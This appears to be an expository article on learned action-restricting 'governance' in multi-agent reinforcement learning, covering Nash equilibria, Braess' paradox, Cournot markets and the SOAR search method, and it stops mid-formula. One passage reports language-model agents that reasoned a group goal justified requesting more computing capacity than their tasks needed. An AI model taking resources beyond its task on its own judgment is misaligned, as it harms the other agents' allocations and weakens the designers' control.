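# Learned restrictors in multi-agent reinforcement learning: limiting agents' actions to raise total reward

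## Self-interested agents, total reward and the idea of a restrictor

A restrictor is a learning program that decides, step by step, which actions each member of a group of decision-makers may take. It can only remove options and later restore them, and it does not give rewards, impose fines or change the decision-makers' goals. Its usual purpose is to raise the group's total reward, because self-interested decision-makers who each choose sensibly often end up with less in total than they could have had. Restrictors are part of the study of multi-agent systems, a field between computer science and game theory that covers several decision-makers acting on one environment, such as drivers on a road network or firms in a market. Nearly all the direct evidence on learned restrictors was published between 2020 and 2024 by one research group at the University of Mannheim in Germany and its collaborators.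 Their papers often call the restrictor "the governance".

### One round of play

An agent is anything, such as a person, robot or program, that perceives its surroundings and chooses what to do in pursuit of a goal. Its actions are the options open to it, its reward is a number that measures how well a result suits it, and its policy is its way of choosing, which may involve chance. These terms follow Oesterle's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, which gathers most of the Mannheim work. A self-interested agent tries to raise its own reward and gives no weight to others' rewards.

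The simplest setting is the normal-form game, in which all agents choose once, at the same time, and their combined choices determine each agent's reward. Suppose two flatmates share a kitchen, and each can clean up after cooking or leave the mess. The first number in each cell is the reward of the flatmate choosing the row.

| | Clean | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Leave** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

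The numbers are those of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this type. They follow the version in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and machine learning.

A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest reward while the others' actions stay fixed. If the second flatmate cleans, the first gets 3 for cleaning and 5 for leaving. If the second leaves, the first gets 0 for cleaning and 1 for leaving. Leaving is the best response either way, and the same holds with the roles swapped. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every agent's choice is a best response to the rest. In symbols, a combination a* is an equilibrium if

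rᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every action aᵢ open to it,

where rᵢ is agent i's reward and a₋ᵢ* stands for the choices of everyone else. The kitchen has exactly one equilibrium, in which both leave the mess and get 1 each.

Social welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards, and the social optimum is the combination of actions with the highest social welfare. Here the optimum is for both flatmates to clean, which gives a welfare of 6, compared with 2 at the equilibrium. Either flatmate could gain 2 by leaving the mess while the other cleans, so flatmates who correctly pursue their own reward will not stay at the optimum.

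Adding up rewards assumes that a reward of 3 is worth as much to one agent as to another. This assumption matters when the agents are people or belong to different owners. An alternative is to measure the reward of the worst-off agent. Oesterle's framework accepts any function that assigns a value to the states of the system, so the designer can give the restrictor an objective other than social welfare, though social welfare is the most natural choice.

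A game can also have several equilibria, some with higher welfare than others. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two hunters can pursue a stag together for 4 each or settle for hares at 3 each. Both outcomes are equilibria, one with a welfare of 8 and the other with 6. We can therefore infer little about how well agents are doing from the fact that they have reached an equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices, so agents can reach one only by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

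Oesterle argues that agents could resolve a dilemma like the kitchen one themselves, either by punishing a defector in later rounds, provided that the threat is credible, or by making a binding agreement, but that a one-off game allows neither. Oesterle grants that people do manage this with trust, contracts and reciprocity, though not reliably. Simple artificial agents usually have none of these.

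Another possible remedy is to give each agent the goal of maximizing total reward, but this can make the outcome worse. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four language-model agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each sees what all four tasks need and submits one request. With no cap on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini agents told to maximize their own payoff reached a mean efficiency of 0.997 across 24 simulated worlds. In the same worlds, agents told to maximize total welfare reached only 0.825. Some of them reasoned that a group goal justified requesting more than their own task needed, and when several did so at once, the proportional division misallocated capacity. This result comes from one small model in one set-up, but it suggests that giving agents a shared goal doesn't guarantee a better total if they don't coordinate.

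### Play over time

Most situations of interest last longer than one round, and what agents do now changes what they face next. The standard model for this is the partially observable stochastic game, which adds three things to the one-shot game.

The first addition is a state, meaning everything about the environment that matters at a given moment, such as the dishes in the sink and the food left in the fridge. The second is observations, since an agent may see only part of the state. A flatmate who comes home late, for example, may look only at the sink. The third is a transition function δ, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. At each step, each agent i receives its observation σᵢ(s) of the state s, and its policy πᵢ turns that observation into an action. The joint action produces rewards, and the next state is drawn according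 to δ. The model reduces to the normal-form game if there is only one state and one round, and to a Markov decision process, the basic model of machine learning by trial and error, if there is only one agent and it sees the whole state.

An agent in such a game cares about its return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

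Partial observation is harder to deal with when there are several agents than when there is one. A single agent can summarize everything it has seen as a set of probabilities over the possible states without losing anything. Garrido-Merchán explains that two agents cannot do this, because what each agent will do depends on what it has seen. Each must therefore also reason about the other's history and about the other's beliefs regarding its own, and in general no finite summary is enough for that.

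Reinforcement learning is the usual way for an agent to find a good policy without knowing the rules of the environment. The agent tries actions, observes the rewards that follow and comes to favour the actions that did well. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, it keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate slightly toward the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate available in the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another in case the estimates are wrong. Modern versions replace the table with a neural network. For a single agent in a fixed environment, Q-learning provably reaches the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and adjusts its estimates at a suitably declining rate. This guarantee no longer applies when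 other agents are learning at the same time, because their changing behaviour means the environment isn't fixed.

Learning of this kind does not lead agents out of a dilemma. A flatmate who learns by trial and error finds that leaving the mess gives a higher reward than cleaning it, whether the other flatmate cleans (5 against 3) or not (1 against 0), and so drifts toward leaving it. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small experiment where damage carries over from one step to the next. An agent moves along a line and can go fast with heavy pollution, go slowly with moderate pollution, or take a detour that reduces its own reward but cleans up pollution. Trained by Q-learning on its own reward, it overwhelmingly goes fast, pollution accumulates and welfare stays low. A simple subsidy shifts it toward the detour and welfare rises. The paper concludes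 that incentive schemes are necessary to align selfish learning with social welfare. That seems too strong, since the experiment compares a subsidy only with no intervention. It shows that a subsidy can work but does not test whether something else would.

### Four places to intervene

Oesterle identifies four points at which an outsider can act on the loop between agents and environment.

1. What agents observe. A landlord could put a camera over the sink.
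2. What agents get rewarded for. The landlord could fine whoever leaves a mess, which is a form of reward shaping.
3. What agents may do. A kitchen door that stays locked until the cook has washed up removes the option of walking away.
4. How the world responds. A dishwasher changes what a dirty plate leads to.

He sets the first and the last aside as somewhat artificial and of little practical use. For observations, that judgement looks hasty. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* also tested a cap of 30 units per request that applied whether or not the agents could see it. Among agents who needed less than 30 units and whose goal was total welfare, requests at the cap rose from 2 in 256 when it was hidden to 16 in 256 when it was visible. The numbers are small, but a restrictor that shows agents what they are allowed to do also gives them information, and they may react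 to that information as well as to the restriction.

The restrictor limits the actions available to agents and leaves the transition function unchanged. Pernpeintner (2021), in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, compares the transition function to the laws of nature, which nobody can amend, and the restrictor to a legislature. Formally, a restriction is a subset of an agent's full action set, and the agent may choose freely within it. The system enforces the restriction, so a forbidden action has probability zero.

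Oesterle argues for restricting agents' actions because the restrictor needs no budget for rewards, no access to the agents' internal workings, no willingness on their part to cooperate and no knowledge of their individual reward functions. I would qualify this last advantage in only one respect, if the objective is social welfare.

 Something must then report the total to the restrictor, even if nobody reports the parts.

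A single agent that chooses well never gains from having fewer actions, because the best of fewer options is at most as good as the best of more. Several agents can gain, because removing an action can change the equilibrium. Forbidding both flatmates to leave the mess raises welfare from 2 to 6, but that rule leaves them no choice, and anyone who can read the table could have imposed it. The harder question is whether a learner that starts without the table, and can only remove options, can raise total reward by watching what agents do and what follows. Oesterle also prefers the lightest of the restrictions that do equally well, partly because agents know things about their own interests that the restrictor does not.

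### The research line

One person did most of the work, under two names. The University of Mannheim's staff page *Dr. Michael Oesterle* lists publications under the name Pernpeintner until 2021 and Oesterle from 2022. The university's project page *Self-Learning Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* traces the idea to the "electronic institution", a component that earlier research on rules and norms had added to multi-agent systems.

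The project began from nearly the opposite position. In the doctoral proposal *Achieving Emergent Governance in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, Pernpeintner (2020) planned a governing player that would watch the other agents' actions and respond by changing the environment. Pernpeintner "explicitly" wanted to avoid prohibiting actions, though one research question was whether full autonomy is compatible with effective governance and, if not, which restrictions are necessary.

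By 2021 Oesterle had adopted restriction as the method. In the extended abstract of that year, the restrictor learns from observed actions alone. A longer conference paper followed, *Governing Black-Box Agents in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, written with the thesis supervisors, Christian Bartelt and Heiner Stuckenschmidt. In 2022 the three of them and Stefan Lüdtke published *Self-learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, which trains the restrictor by reinforcement learning. Oesterle spent part of that year at Texas A&M University with Guni Sharon. In their 2023 paper, *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, they look for one restriction, identical for all players, that leads to the best equilibrium. They compute this restriction from a known game rather than learning it by trial and error.

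Oesterle published two papers with Tim Grams and others in 2024. *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* supplies software for adding restrictors to a common multi-agent learning toolkit, and *RAISE the Bar* tests restrictions on traffic networks. Oesterle submitted the thesis in February 2024 and defended it in July. Nearly all of its core chapters had been peer-reviewed at conferences or workshops, but the same few people proposed the method, wrote the software and ran the tests, and all three reviewers of the thesis had co-written papers in the series.

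Follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 appears to be sparse. The August 2026 version of the staff page lists no publication after 2024, and Oesterle's stated interests now include the inner workings of neural networks. The closest recent papers each share half of the idea. In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) compare deleting actions with changing prices and argue that deletion can remove a bad equilibrium that would persist under a tax or subsidy. Their analysis is purely theoretical and includes no learning agent.

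*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) trains a learner to harm another agent by removing its actions. In the largest of the poker games tested, the victim lost 0.09 per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the trained adversary chose which to remove. Poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, so a restrictor could not have raised the total reward. The result still shows that a learner can discover which removals matter most, and that removing actions can do serious damage when the learner has an objective other than raising total reward.

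## When forbidding an action raises total reward, and when it cannot

Predicting the effect of a ban requires solving the game again without the forbidden action. Oesterle and Sharon illustrate this with a small version of Braess' paradox, the finding that closing a road can shorten everyone's journey. They turn the road network into a game with two agents and three actions. Both agents face the same rewards, so this table and those below show only one agent's. The rows are that agent's actions and the columns are the other agent's.

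| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays a** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Plays b** | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| **Plays c** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Action b is dominant, meaning it is an agent's best response whatever the other agent does. It earns 5 against a, while the other two actions earn 0 and 2. It earns 1 against b, while the others earn 0, and it earns 5 against c, while the others earn 2 and 0. Both agents therefore play b and get 1 each, for a total of 2.

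If b is forbidden to both agents, they get 2 each when one plays a and the other plays c, and nothing when they choose the same action. Both (a, c) and (c, a) are equilibria with a total reward of 4, so the ban doubles the total without any payments to the agents.

Oesterle and Sharon count only pure equilibria, in which each agent settles on a single action. The restricted game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent plays a or c with equal probability. If one agent does this, the other earns 1 on average from either a or c, so neither agent gains by changing its strategy. Each agent also earned 1 before the ban, so agents who fail to coordinate on who plays a and who plays c gain nothing on average, and they get 0 in half of the rounds.

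How much this matters depends on the agents. Two agents that learn separately over many rounds will probably move away from the coin toss, because once one favours a, c becomes the better action for the other. But two copies of the same program that choose independently, with the same probabilities, can choose differently at most half of the time, so their total reward averages at most 2.

### Judging a restriction by its worst equilibrium

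A restricted game is the original game with a smaller set of actions. If A is the full action set, shared by all agents, and R is a subset of it, then every agent in the restricted game chooses from R, and the rewards for the remaining combinations stay as they were. Oesterle and Sharon evaluate a restriction by its worst-equilibrium welfare:

S(R) = the lowest value of r₁(a) + … + rₙ(a) among all Nash equilibria a of the game restricted to R.

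In the Braess table, forbidding action b raises S from 2 to 4 if only pure equilibria count. If mixed equilibria also count, S stays at 2, and no other uniform restriction raises it.

S(R) uses the worst equilibrium because the restrictor decides which actions are available but not which equilibrium the agents then reach. The agents will get a total reward of at least S(R), provided that they reach some equilibrium of the type counted. *Generalized games and Optimal Regulation in Economics and collective action problems* (Kiani, 2021) includes, among several criteria for a regulator, one that scores a regulation by its best equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the best equilibrium is already the social optimum, so a regulator who considers only that one finds nothing to fix and misses the risk, shown by the worst equilibrium, that the hunters settle for hares.

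Even the worst equilibrium can be too optimistic a measure, since agents may not reach an equilibrium at all. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider it an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem to predict which equilibrium players will reach. They look for changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off under mild assumptions about play, such as that nobody chooses an action that another action always beats. The ban on b fails this test because without it both agents are certain to play b and get 1, while with it they may both choose a and get 0. Allowing one agent only a and the other only a or c passes the test, because the second agent will choose c and both will get 2.

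Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has any set of removals with such a guarantee is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large games. In their setting, the players themselves promise to give up actions, an idea they take from Deng and Conitzer. *Disarmament Games* shows that players who take turns giving up actions can reach good outcomes that a promise by one player alone could not secure. A restrictor doesn't need the agents' agreement, so it can also impose bans that leave some of them worse off.

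### What a successful ban must remove

Oesterle and Sharon derive a simple condition that any useful restriction must meet. Suppose w is one of the worst equilibria of the unrestricted game, and a restriction still allows every action used in w.

1. In the unrestricted game, no agent gains by switching alone from its action in w to any other action.
2. The restriction adds no actions, so every switch that is still possible was possible before, and it still brings no gain.
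3. Hence w is also an equilibrium of the restricted game. Its total is the same, since the restriction leaves rewards alone.
4. The worst equilibrium of the restricted game is therefore no better than w.

To raise worst-equilibrium welfare, a restriction must therefore remove at least one action used in each of the current worst equilibria, though not necessarily the same action. Suppose two friends independently pick one of three cafés. They get 1 each if they meet at the first or second, 3 each if they meet at the third, and nothing if they miss each other. Among the pure equilibria, meeting at the first café and meeting at the second are the worst, and they have no action in common. Closing only one of these two cafés leaves the worst total at 2. The proof also covers mixed equilibria if "used" means played with a probability above zero.

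The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Oesterle and Sharon point out that the new equilibrium may be far from the old one, and that the restricted game may have no pure equilibrium.

Removing actions only deletes cells from the table, so a restriction can lower the social optimum but never raise it. If the worst equilibrium is already the social optimum, no restriction can increase total reward. In the Braess table, banning b lowers the social optimum from 5 to 4, because the total is highest when exactly one agent plays b.

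### A ban that helps and a ban that hurts

Oesterle, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *RAISE the Bar*, give two more tables with three actions. In the first, a ban works well.

| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays a** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Plays b** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Plays c** | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The only equilibrium is (c, c), with a total reward of 2, while the social optimum is (b, b), with a total of 4. If c is forbidden, b gives each agent a higher reward than a whatever the other agent does, so (b, b) becomes the only equilibrium, pure or mixed. This makes the gain more secure than the one in the Braess table. Forbidding a instead has no effect because neither agent plays a at (c, c), which is consistent with the necessary condition.

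Oesterle and colleagues use three actions because they consider restrictions inappropriate for games with two, such as the prisoner's dilemma. With two actions, a uniform restriction either changes nothing or leaves every agent a single option, as in the kitchen. That is a fair reason to treat two-action games as degenerate, but the game in the table above is only slightly better. Its b and c rows and columns form a prisoner's dilemma, and action a never earns more than b. Banning c therefore leaves two actions, of which a self-interested agent would take only b.

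Two-action games can still show how much depends on the choice of measure. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Leaving aside options that neither country would choose, each can send its navy or make an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send navies, each gets −10. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the pure equilibria, exactly one country sends its navy, and the total is 5. In the mixed equilibrium, each country sends its navy with probability 3/13, and the total averages about 3.1. Forbidding navies gives a certain total of 4, which is a loss if only pure equilibria count and a gain if mixed ones do. Leaving out mixed equilibria therefore makes the ban look worse here, whereas it made the ban look better in the Braess case.

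The second table in Oesterle and colleagues is meant to show a game in which no restriction helps. The printed table gives 1 each to two agents who both play a. The version here corrects this to −1 each.

| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays a** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Plays b** | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Plays c** | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Here (c, c) is the only equilibrium, with a total of 8. If the restrictor forbids c, both agents play b and the total falls to 4. Forbidding a or b leaves (c, c) in place. Allowing only a, only b or only c gives −2, 4 or 8, respectively. No uniform restriction raises the total above 8, although the social optimum is 9, reached when one agent plays b and the other plays c.

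With the printed value, this conclusion is false. Two agents who both play a would get 1 each, and either would get less by switching alone, so (a, a) would be a second equilibrium with a total of 2. Forbidding a would remove it and raise worst-equilibrium welfare from 2 to 8. Oesterle repeats the printed table in the thesis and again describes (c, c) as the only equilibrium. The general point still holds, because the corrected game proves it.

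### One rule for everyone or a rule for each agent

A restrictor that can set a different restriction for each agent can reach the social optimum in any of these games. It finds the combination of actions with the highest total reward and allows each agent only its own action in that combination. Oesterle and Sharon observe that this turns a game between several agents into a single-agent optimization problem. Kiani proves a matching result for finite games. If a regulation is scored by the highest total reward among its equilibria, there is always a regulation that fixes one action per agent and achieves the highest possible score, just as a central planner would.

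Oesterle and colleagues object to centralizing every decision on ethical and legal grounds, and because such a system is fragile and scales badly. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 possible combinations of actions, and a central controller would have to know the value of each. There are only seven possible uniform restrictions for the same agents, because three actions have seven non-empty subsets. Choosing a uniform restriction is harder in another way, because the restrictor can't impose a combination and has to find a set of actions from which self-interested agents will choose well by themselves.

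However, restrictions tailored to each agent can stop short of full control. In the Braess table, it is enough to forbid b to one agent. The free agent then plays b and gets 5, while the restricted agent gets 0 whether it plays a or c, so the total is 5 in every equilibrium, including mixed ones. In the corrected table, forbidding c to one agent leads to the optimum of 9. The drawback is that the agents share the total unequally. In the Braess table, banning b for both could have given them 2 each. In the corrected table, they get 3 and 6 instead of 4 each.

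This is the main attraction of uniform restrictions, which Oesterle and Sharon call fair because every agent has the same actions available. Both agents in the Braess table gain from the ban, at least if they coordinate, and so do both producers in Oesterle and Sharon's other example, a Cournot market. Oesterle and Sharon acknowledge that restrictions do not always benefit every agent.

Kiani gives an example in which a restriction lowers the total cost but leaves one agent worse off. On a single-lane motorway, the slowest driver sets the pace for everyone. All drivers but one prefer 100 km/h, and the last prefers 70 and can drive at most 90. Each driver's cost is the difference between the actual pace and the one they prefer. With nine faster drivers, the total cost at a pace of 70 is 270. The optimal rule, a minimum speed of 90 for everyone, reduces the total to 110 but raises the slow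 driver's cost from 0 to 20. Oesterle distinguishes fairness of treatment from fairness of outcome, and this rule is fair only in the first sense.

Uniform restrictions work least well in games where the agents should take different actions, which Oesterle and Sharon list as a fundamental limitation of their approach. The proof of the necessary condition gives a quick test for two agents. If the social optimum has one agent playing x and the other y, a uniform restriction that permits it must allow both actions to both agents. If the optimum is stable under some such restriction, it is also stable when x and y are the only actions left, so it is enough to check that smaller game. In the Braess table, the optimum pairs a with b, and the agent playing a would switch to b to get 1 instead of 0. In the corrected table, the agent playing b would switch to c to get 4 instead of 3, so no uniform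 restriction can make the optimum an equilibrium in either table.

A game can pass the test and still not benefit from a uniform ban, which forbids the same action to every agent. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, study resources that only one agent can use at a time, such as a radio channel. With two agents, the outcome in which one transmits and the other waits is stable and efficient, but unfair. The mixed equilibrium is fair but wasteful, because the agents sometimes collide and sometimes both wait. Forbidding both agents to transmit leaves the channel empty, and forbidding both to wait guarantees a collision.

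Cigler and Faltings instead give all agents a shared random number and let them learn what to do for each value. In their channel game, the agents learn to use the channel efficiently, and the result becomes fairer as the range of numbers grows. This method changes what agents observe without restricting their actions.

A restrictor could get a similar effect by alternating which agent it restricts, as a traffic light stops one direction and then the other. If the agents play the Braess game repeatedly and treat each round separately, forbidding b to one agent in odd rounds and the other in even rounds gives them an average of 2.5 each, compared with at most 2 each under a permanent ban for both. This requires the restrictor to tell the agents apart, and the agents to stay long enough for their turns to even out.

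## Searching for the best restriction when the game is known

A game with three actions has only seven uniform restrictions, so anyone who knows the rewards can test them all. Testing every restriction is impossible when an action is a quantity, such as a firm's output or the share of traffic sent down a road, because an interval has infinitely many subsets. For this case, Oesterle and Sharon designed the Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor (SOAR), renamed AROGU in Oesterle's thesis. It searches for the uniform restriction whose worst equilibrium has the highest welfare.

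SOAR does not learn. It needs every agent's reward function from the start, so it lacks one of the advantages that Oesterle claims for restrictions. It is mainly useful as a benchmark for how much a uniform restriction could achieve in a given game.

### A market with two firms

Oesterle and Sharon's main example is a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. The Mannheim group later used the same market to train restrictors.

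Two firms make the same good at a cost of 12 per unit, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first firm's profit is

q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂ − 12) = q₁ × (108 − q₁ − q₂).

For a given q₂, this profit is zero at q₁ = 0 and at q₁ = 108 − q₂, and it peaks halfway between them. The first firm's best response is therefore 54 − q₂/2. Both firms are at their best response only when each produces 36. The price is then 48 and each firm earns 36 × 36 = 1,296.

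Both firms would earn more by producing less. If each produces 27, the price is 66 and each earns 27 × 54 = 1,458. This is the highest possible joint profit, because joint profit is Q × (108 − Q), where Q is total output, and it peaks at Q = 54. But the firms will not stay there if they are free to choose, because a firm whose rival produces 27 does best by producing 40.5, which earns it about 1,640.

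### How the search works

A restriction cannot help if it leaves the worst equilibrium in place, as the necessary condition in the previous section shows. SOAR therefore removes only actions at or near those used in that equilibrium.

1. Put the full interval of actions on a waiting list, and record its worst-equilibrium welfare as the best so far.
2. Take the first restriction off the list and call the oracle, a procedure that returns the worst equilibrium under that restriction.
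3. For each action used in that equilibrium, create a new restriction by removing the action and everything within a small distance ε of it.
4. Drop the new restriction if it is empty or has come up before. Otherwise add it to the end of the list, and record it if its worst-equilibrium welfare is the highest so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty, then return the recorded restriction.

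The search is breadth-first, so it tries every restriction it can reach with one cut before any that needs two, and so on.

The table below applies these steps to the Cournot market with ε = 3, a much coarser value than in Oesterle and Sharon's experiments. It follows only the branch of the search that leads to each firm producing 27. The outputs at the two edges of each gap are allowed.

| Cuts | Forbidden outputs | Worst equilibrium | Joint profit |
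|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 36 and 36 | 2,592 |
| 1 | between 33 and 39 | 39 and 33 | 2,592 |
| 2 | between 33 and 42 | 42 and 33 | 2,475 |
| 3 | between 33 and 45 | 33 and 33 | 2,772 |
| 4 | between 30 and 45 | 45 and 30 | 2,475 |
| 5 | between 30 and 48 | 48 and 30 | 2,340 |
| 6 | between 30 and 51 | 30 and 30 | 2,880 |
| 7 | between 27 and 51 | 51 and 27 | 2,340 |
| 8 | between 27 and 54 | 54 and 27 | 2,187 |
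| 9 | between 27 and 57 | 27 and 27 | 2,916 |

The first cut doesn't raise joint profit, because one firm moves up to 39, the other moves down to 33, and total output stays at 72. The second cut lowers joint profit, and so would cutting around 33 instead. A search that kept only the cuts that raised joint profit would reject the first cut and stop. SOAR has to follow the unpromising branches too, which is why it can require a lot of computation.

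### A gap or a cap

The simplest way to hold both firms at 27 is to cap each firm's output at 27. A firm's unrestricted best response to any output up to 27 is at least 40.5, so under the cap its best choice is 27 whatever the other firm does. The cap forbids 81 of the 108 units in the action interval, so the degree of restriction (the share of actions that is forbidden) is 75%.

Oesterle and Sharon instead derive a gap from 27 to 54, which forbids only 25% of the actions. A firm whose rival produces 27 would like to produce 40.5, which is forbidden. Its profit falls equally on both sides of 40.5, so it chooses the closer edge of the gap. If the upper edge is further from 40.5 than the lower one, the firm produces 27.

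The distances from 40.5 to 27 and to 54 are both 13.5, so a gap that ends at 54 leaves the firm indifferent between the two. The outputs (54, 27) are therefore also an equilibrium, because neither firm can gain by switching alone. The first earns 54 × 27 = 1,458, the same as it would get at 27, and the second earns 27 × 27 = 729, the most it can get against 54. Their joint profit of 2,187 is below the 2,592 that the firms earn without any restriction, so by the paper's own measure this gap is worse than no restriction. Oesterle and Sharon's appendix lists this tie as a possible case but then describes (27, 27) as the only equilibrium.

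Widening the gap slightly fixes the problem. If the firms may produce at most 27 or at least 55, then (27, 27) is the only equilibrium and the degree of restriction is about 26%. Mixed equilibria don't change this, because a firm's expected profit from any output depends only on the other firm's average output, and both firms' choices are best responses only when each averages 27. SOAR also makes this correction if the oracle actually returns the worst equilibrium. In the table, the eighth cut produces the faulty gap and the ninth widens it.

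A smaller, technical problem is that the stated optimum, taken literally, has no pure equilibrium. Oesterle and Sharon build restrictions from intervals that include their lower end but exclude their upper end, so the optimum allows every output below 27 but not 27 itself. A firm therefore has no largest output below 27 to choose. Allowing 27 solves this.

Ties also arise when quantities come in whole units. In a Cournot example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the only equilibrium with continuous outputs is for each firm to produce 3. When the firms must choose whole numbers, (2, 4) and (4, 2) also become equilibria. Joint profit is 18 in all three, but in the two new equilibria one firm earns twice as much as the other. Rounding is a restriction too, and it can unintentionally change how profit is divided.

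The degrees of restriction, 25% for the gap and 75% for the cap, also exaggerate how much more freedom the gap preserves. No firm in this market ever does best by producing more than 54, so being allowed to produce 60 or 90 doesn't help it, and the two rules leave almost the same useful outputs. The cap is also more robust. With the gap from 27 to 55, a firm that expects its rival to produce 20 does best at 55, so a mistake or an experiment by one firm can lead the other to jump to 55. Under the cap, 27 is best whatever the rival does. A designer worried about learning agents might reasonably prefer the cap despite its higher degree of restriction.

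### What the optimality theorem requires

Oesterle and Sharon prove that SOAR finds an optimal restriction under three assumptions:

- every restricted game has a pure equilibrium
- the oracle always returns the worst one
- ε is small enough

The theorem also assumes that an action is a single number from a bounded interval and that a restriction consists of finitely many intervals.

The proof shows that at every stage, either the recorded restriction is already optimal or the waiting list still contains a restriction that further cuts can reduce to an optimal one. Suppose the search takes such a restriction R off the list, and R contains the optimal restriction R*. If R is not optimal, its worst equilibrium must use some action that R* forbids, because otherwise it would still be an equilibrium under R*. SOAR makes a cut around each action in the equilibrium, including this one. If the cut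 is small enough to miss R*, the new restriction still contains R* and goes on the list. The list eventually empties, and at that point the recorded restriction must be optimal.

The third assumption can be hard to satisfy. The theorem gives no way to tell in advance how small ε must be, and if an action sits exactly on the edge of the optimal restriction, a cut around it removes part of that restriction however small ε is. In practice, the loss may be small. With ε = 5 in the Cournot market, the search cannot place an edge at 27, but it can place one at 26, which gives a joint profit of 2,912 instead of 2,916. Oesterle and Sharon report that changing ε by a factor of five altered worst-equilibrium welfare by less than 1% in both of their games. These results support using SOAR as an approximate method, but the proof still depends on the third assumption.

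The oracle is a bigger assumption. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proved that even for symmetric two-player games, it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium reaches a given total reward, or whether there is more than one equilibrium. The second result matters most here, because we can't be sure an equilibrium is the worst without knowing whether there are others. Both results include mixed equilibria, whereas SOAR covers only pure ones. Pure equilibria are easy to find in a small payoff table by checking every cell, but this method doesn't work for games with continuous actions.

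Oesterle and Sharon build an oracle for games with quadratic rewards, which include both of their test games. If an agent's reward has a peak, its best response is the action at the peak when the restriction allows it. Otherwise, its best response is the better of the nearest allowed actions on either side. The oracle first checks whether the restriction still allows the unrestricted equilibrium. If not, it has the agents respond to each other in turn and lists the combinations of actions where this process could settle. Oesterle and Sharon do not prove that the list always includes the worst equilibrium, so the experiments use a weaker oracle than the theorem requires.

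### Results and cost in the Cournot market

The market size, λ, is the highest possible price minus the unit cost, and equals 108 in the example. Oesterle and Sharon ran SOAR with ε = 0.1 for every whole-number λ from 10 to 200. The restrictions it found raised welfare in the worst equilibrium by about 12.5% and had a degree of restriction of about 25%, as their calculations predicted. The predicted gain is exactly 12.5% because the firms' joint profit is 2λ²/9 in free play and λ²/4 at their optimum.

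Changing λ only rescales the market, so the runs repeat one problem at different resolutions, and their consistency is less impressive than the number of runs suggests. They show that the program works on a game whose answer was already known, but they give little evidence about games with more agents or several equilibria.

Cost was the more open question. Each cut removes an action at least ε away from all earlier ones, so a chain of cuts on an interval of length L can have at most about L/ε steps. If every equilibrium uses at most k different actions, each step has at most k branches, which gives an upper bound of roughly

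k^(L/ε) restrictions.

For the market with λ = 108 and ε = 0.1, this is 2¹⁰⁸⁰, far more than any computer could check. The actual number of oracle calls grew only with the square of λ. The curve Oesterle and Sharon fitted to their data, 8.33λ² + 8λ − 1.45, gives about 98,000 calls for λ = 108.

They attribute the saving to SOAR's pruning, which skips restrictions that leave the worst equilibrium in place. The structure of the Cournot game explains the exact rate. Every restriction in the search is a single gap around the free equilibrium at λ/3, fully described by how far it extends below and above that point. Different sequences of cuts often produce the same gap, and SOAR examines each gap only once. It also moves an edge only when the worst equilibrium uses that edge, which keeps either distance from growing much beyond twice the other. Counting the gaps that satisfy these limits gives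 about λ²/(12ε²), or 8.33λ² when ε = 0.1, which matches the leading term of the fitted curve.

The quadratic growth is therefore a property of this market. A game with several separate equilibria could require several gaps, each with two edges, and the number of combinations would grow much faster. By the same formula, halving ε quadruples the number of oracle calls even in the Cournot market. These counts also assume that all oracle calls are equally fast, which is reasonable for quadratic rewards but not in general.

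Faster methods may not exist for all games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study the stricter goal of leaving no player worse off. They find that even checking one proposed set of removals is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem that no known method solves quickly in every case.

### Braess' paradox with divided traffic

The second test game is a continuous version of Braess' paradox. Two agents each send one unit of traffic from the same start to the same destination. Each can divide its traffic between a shortcut and a slower route of its own. The first agent sends a share x₁ through the shortcut, and its reward is

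−4x₁² + (b − 5)x₁ − 4x₂ + 17,

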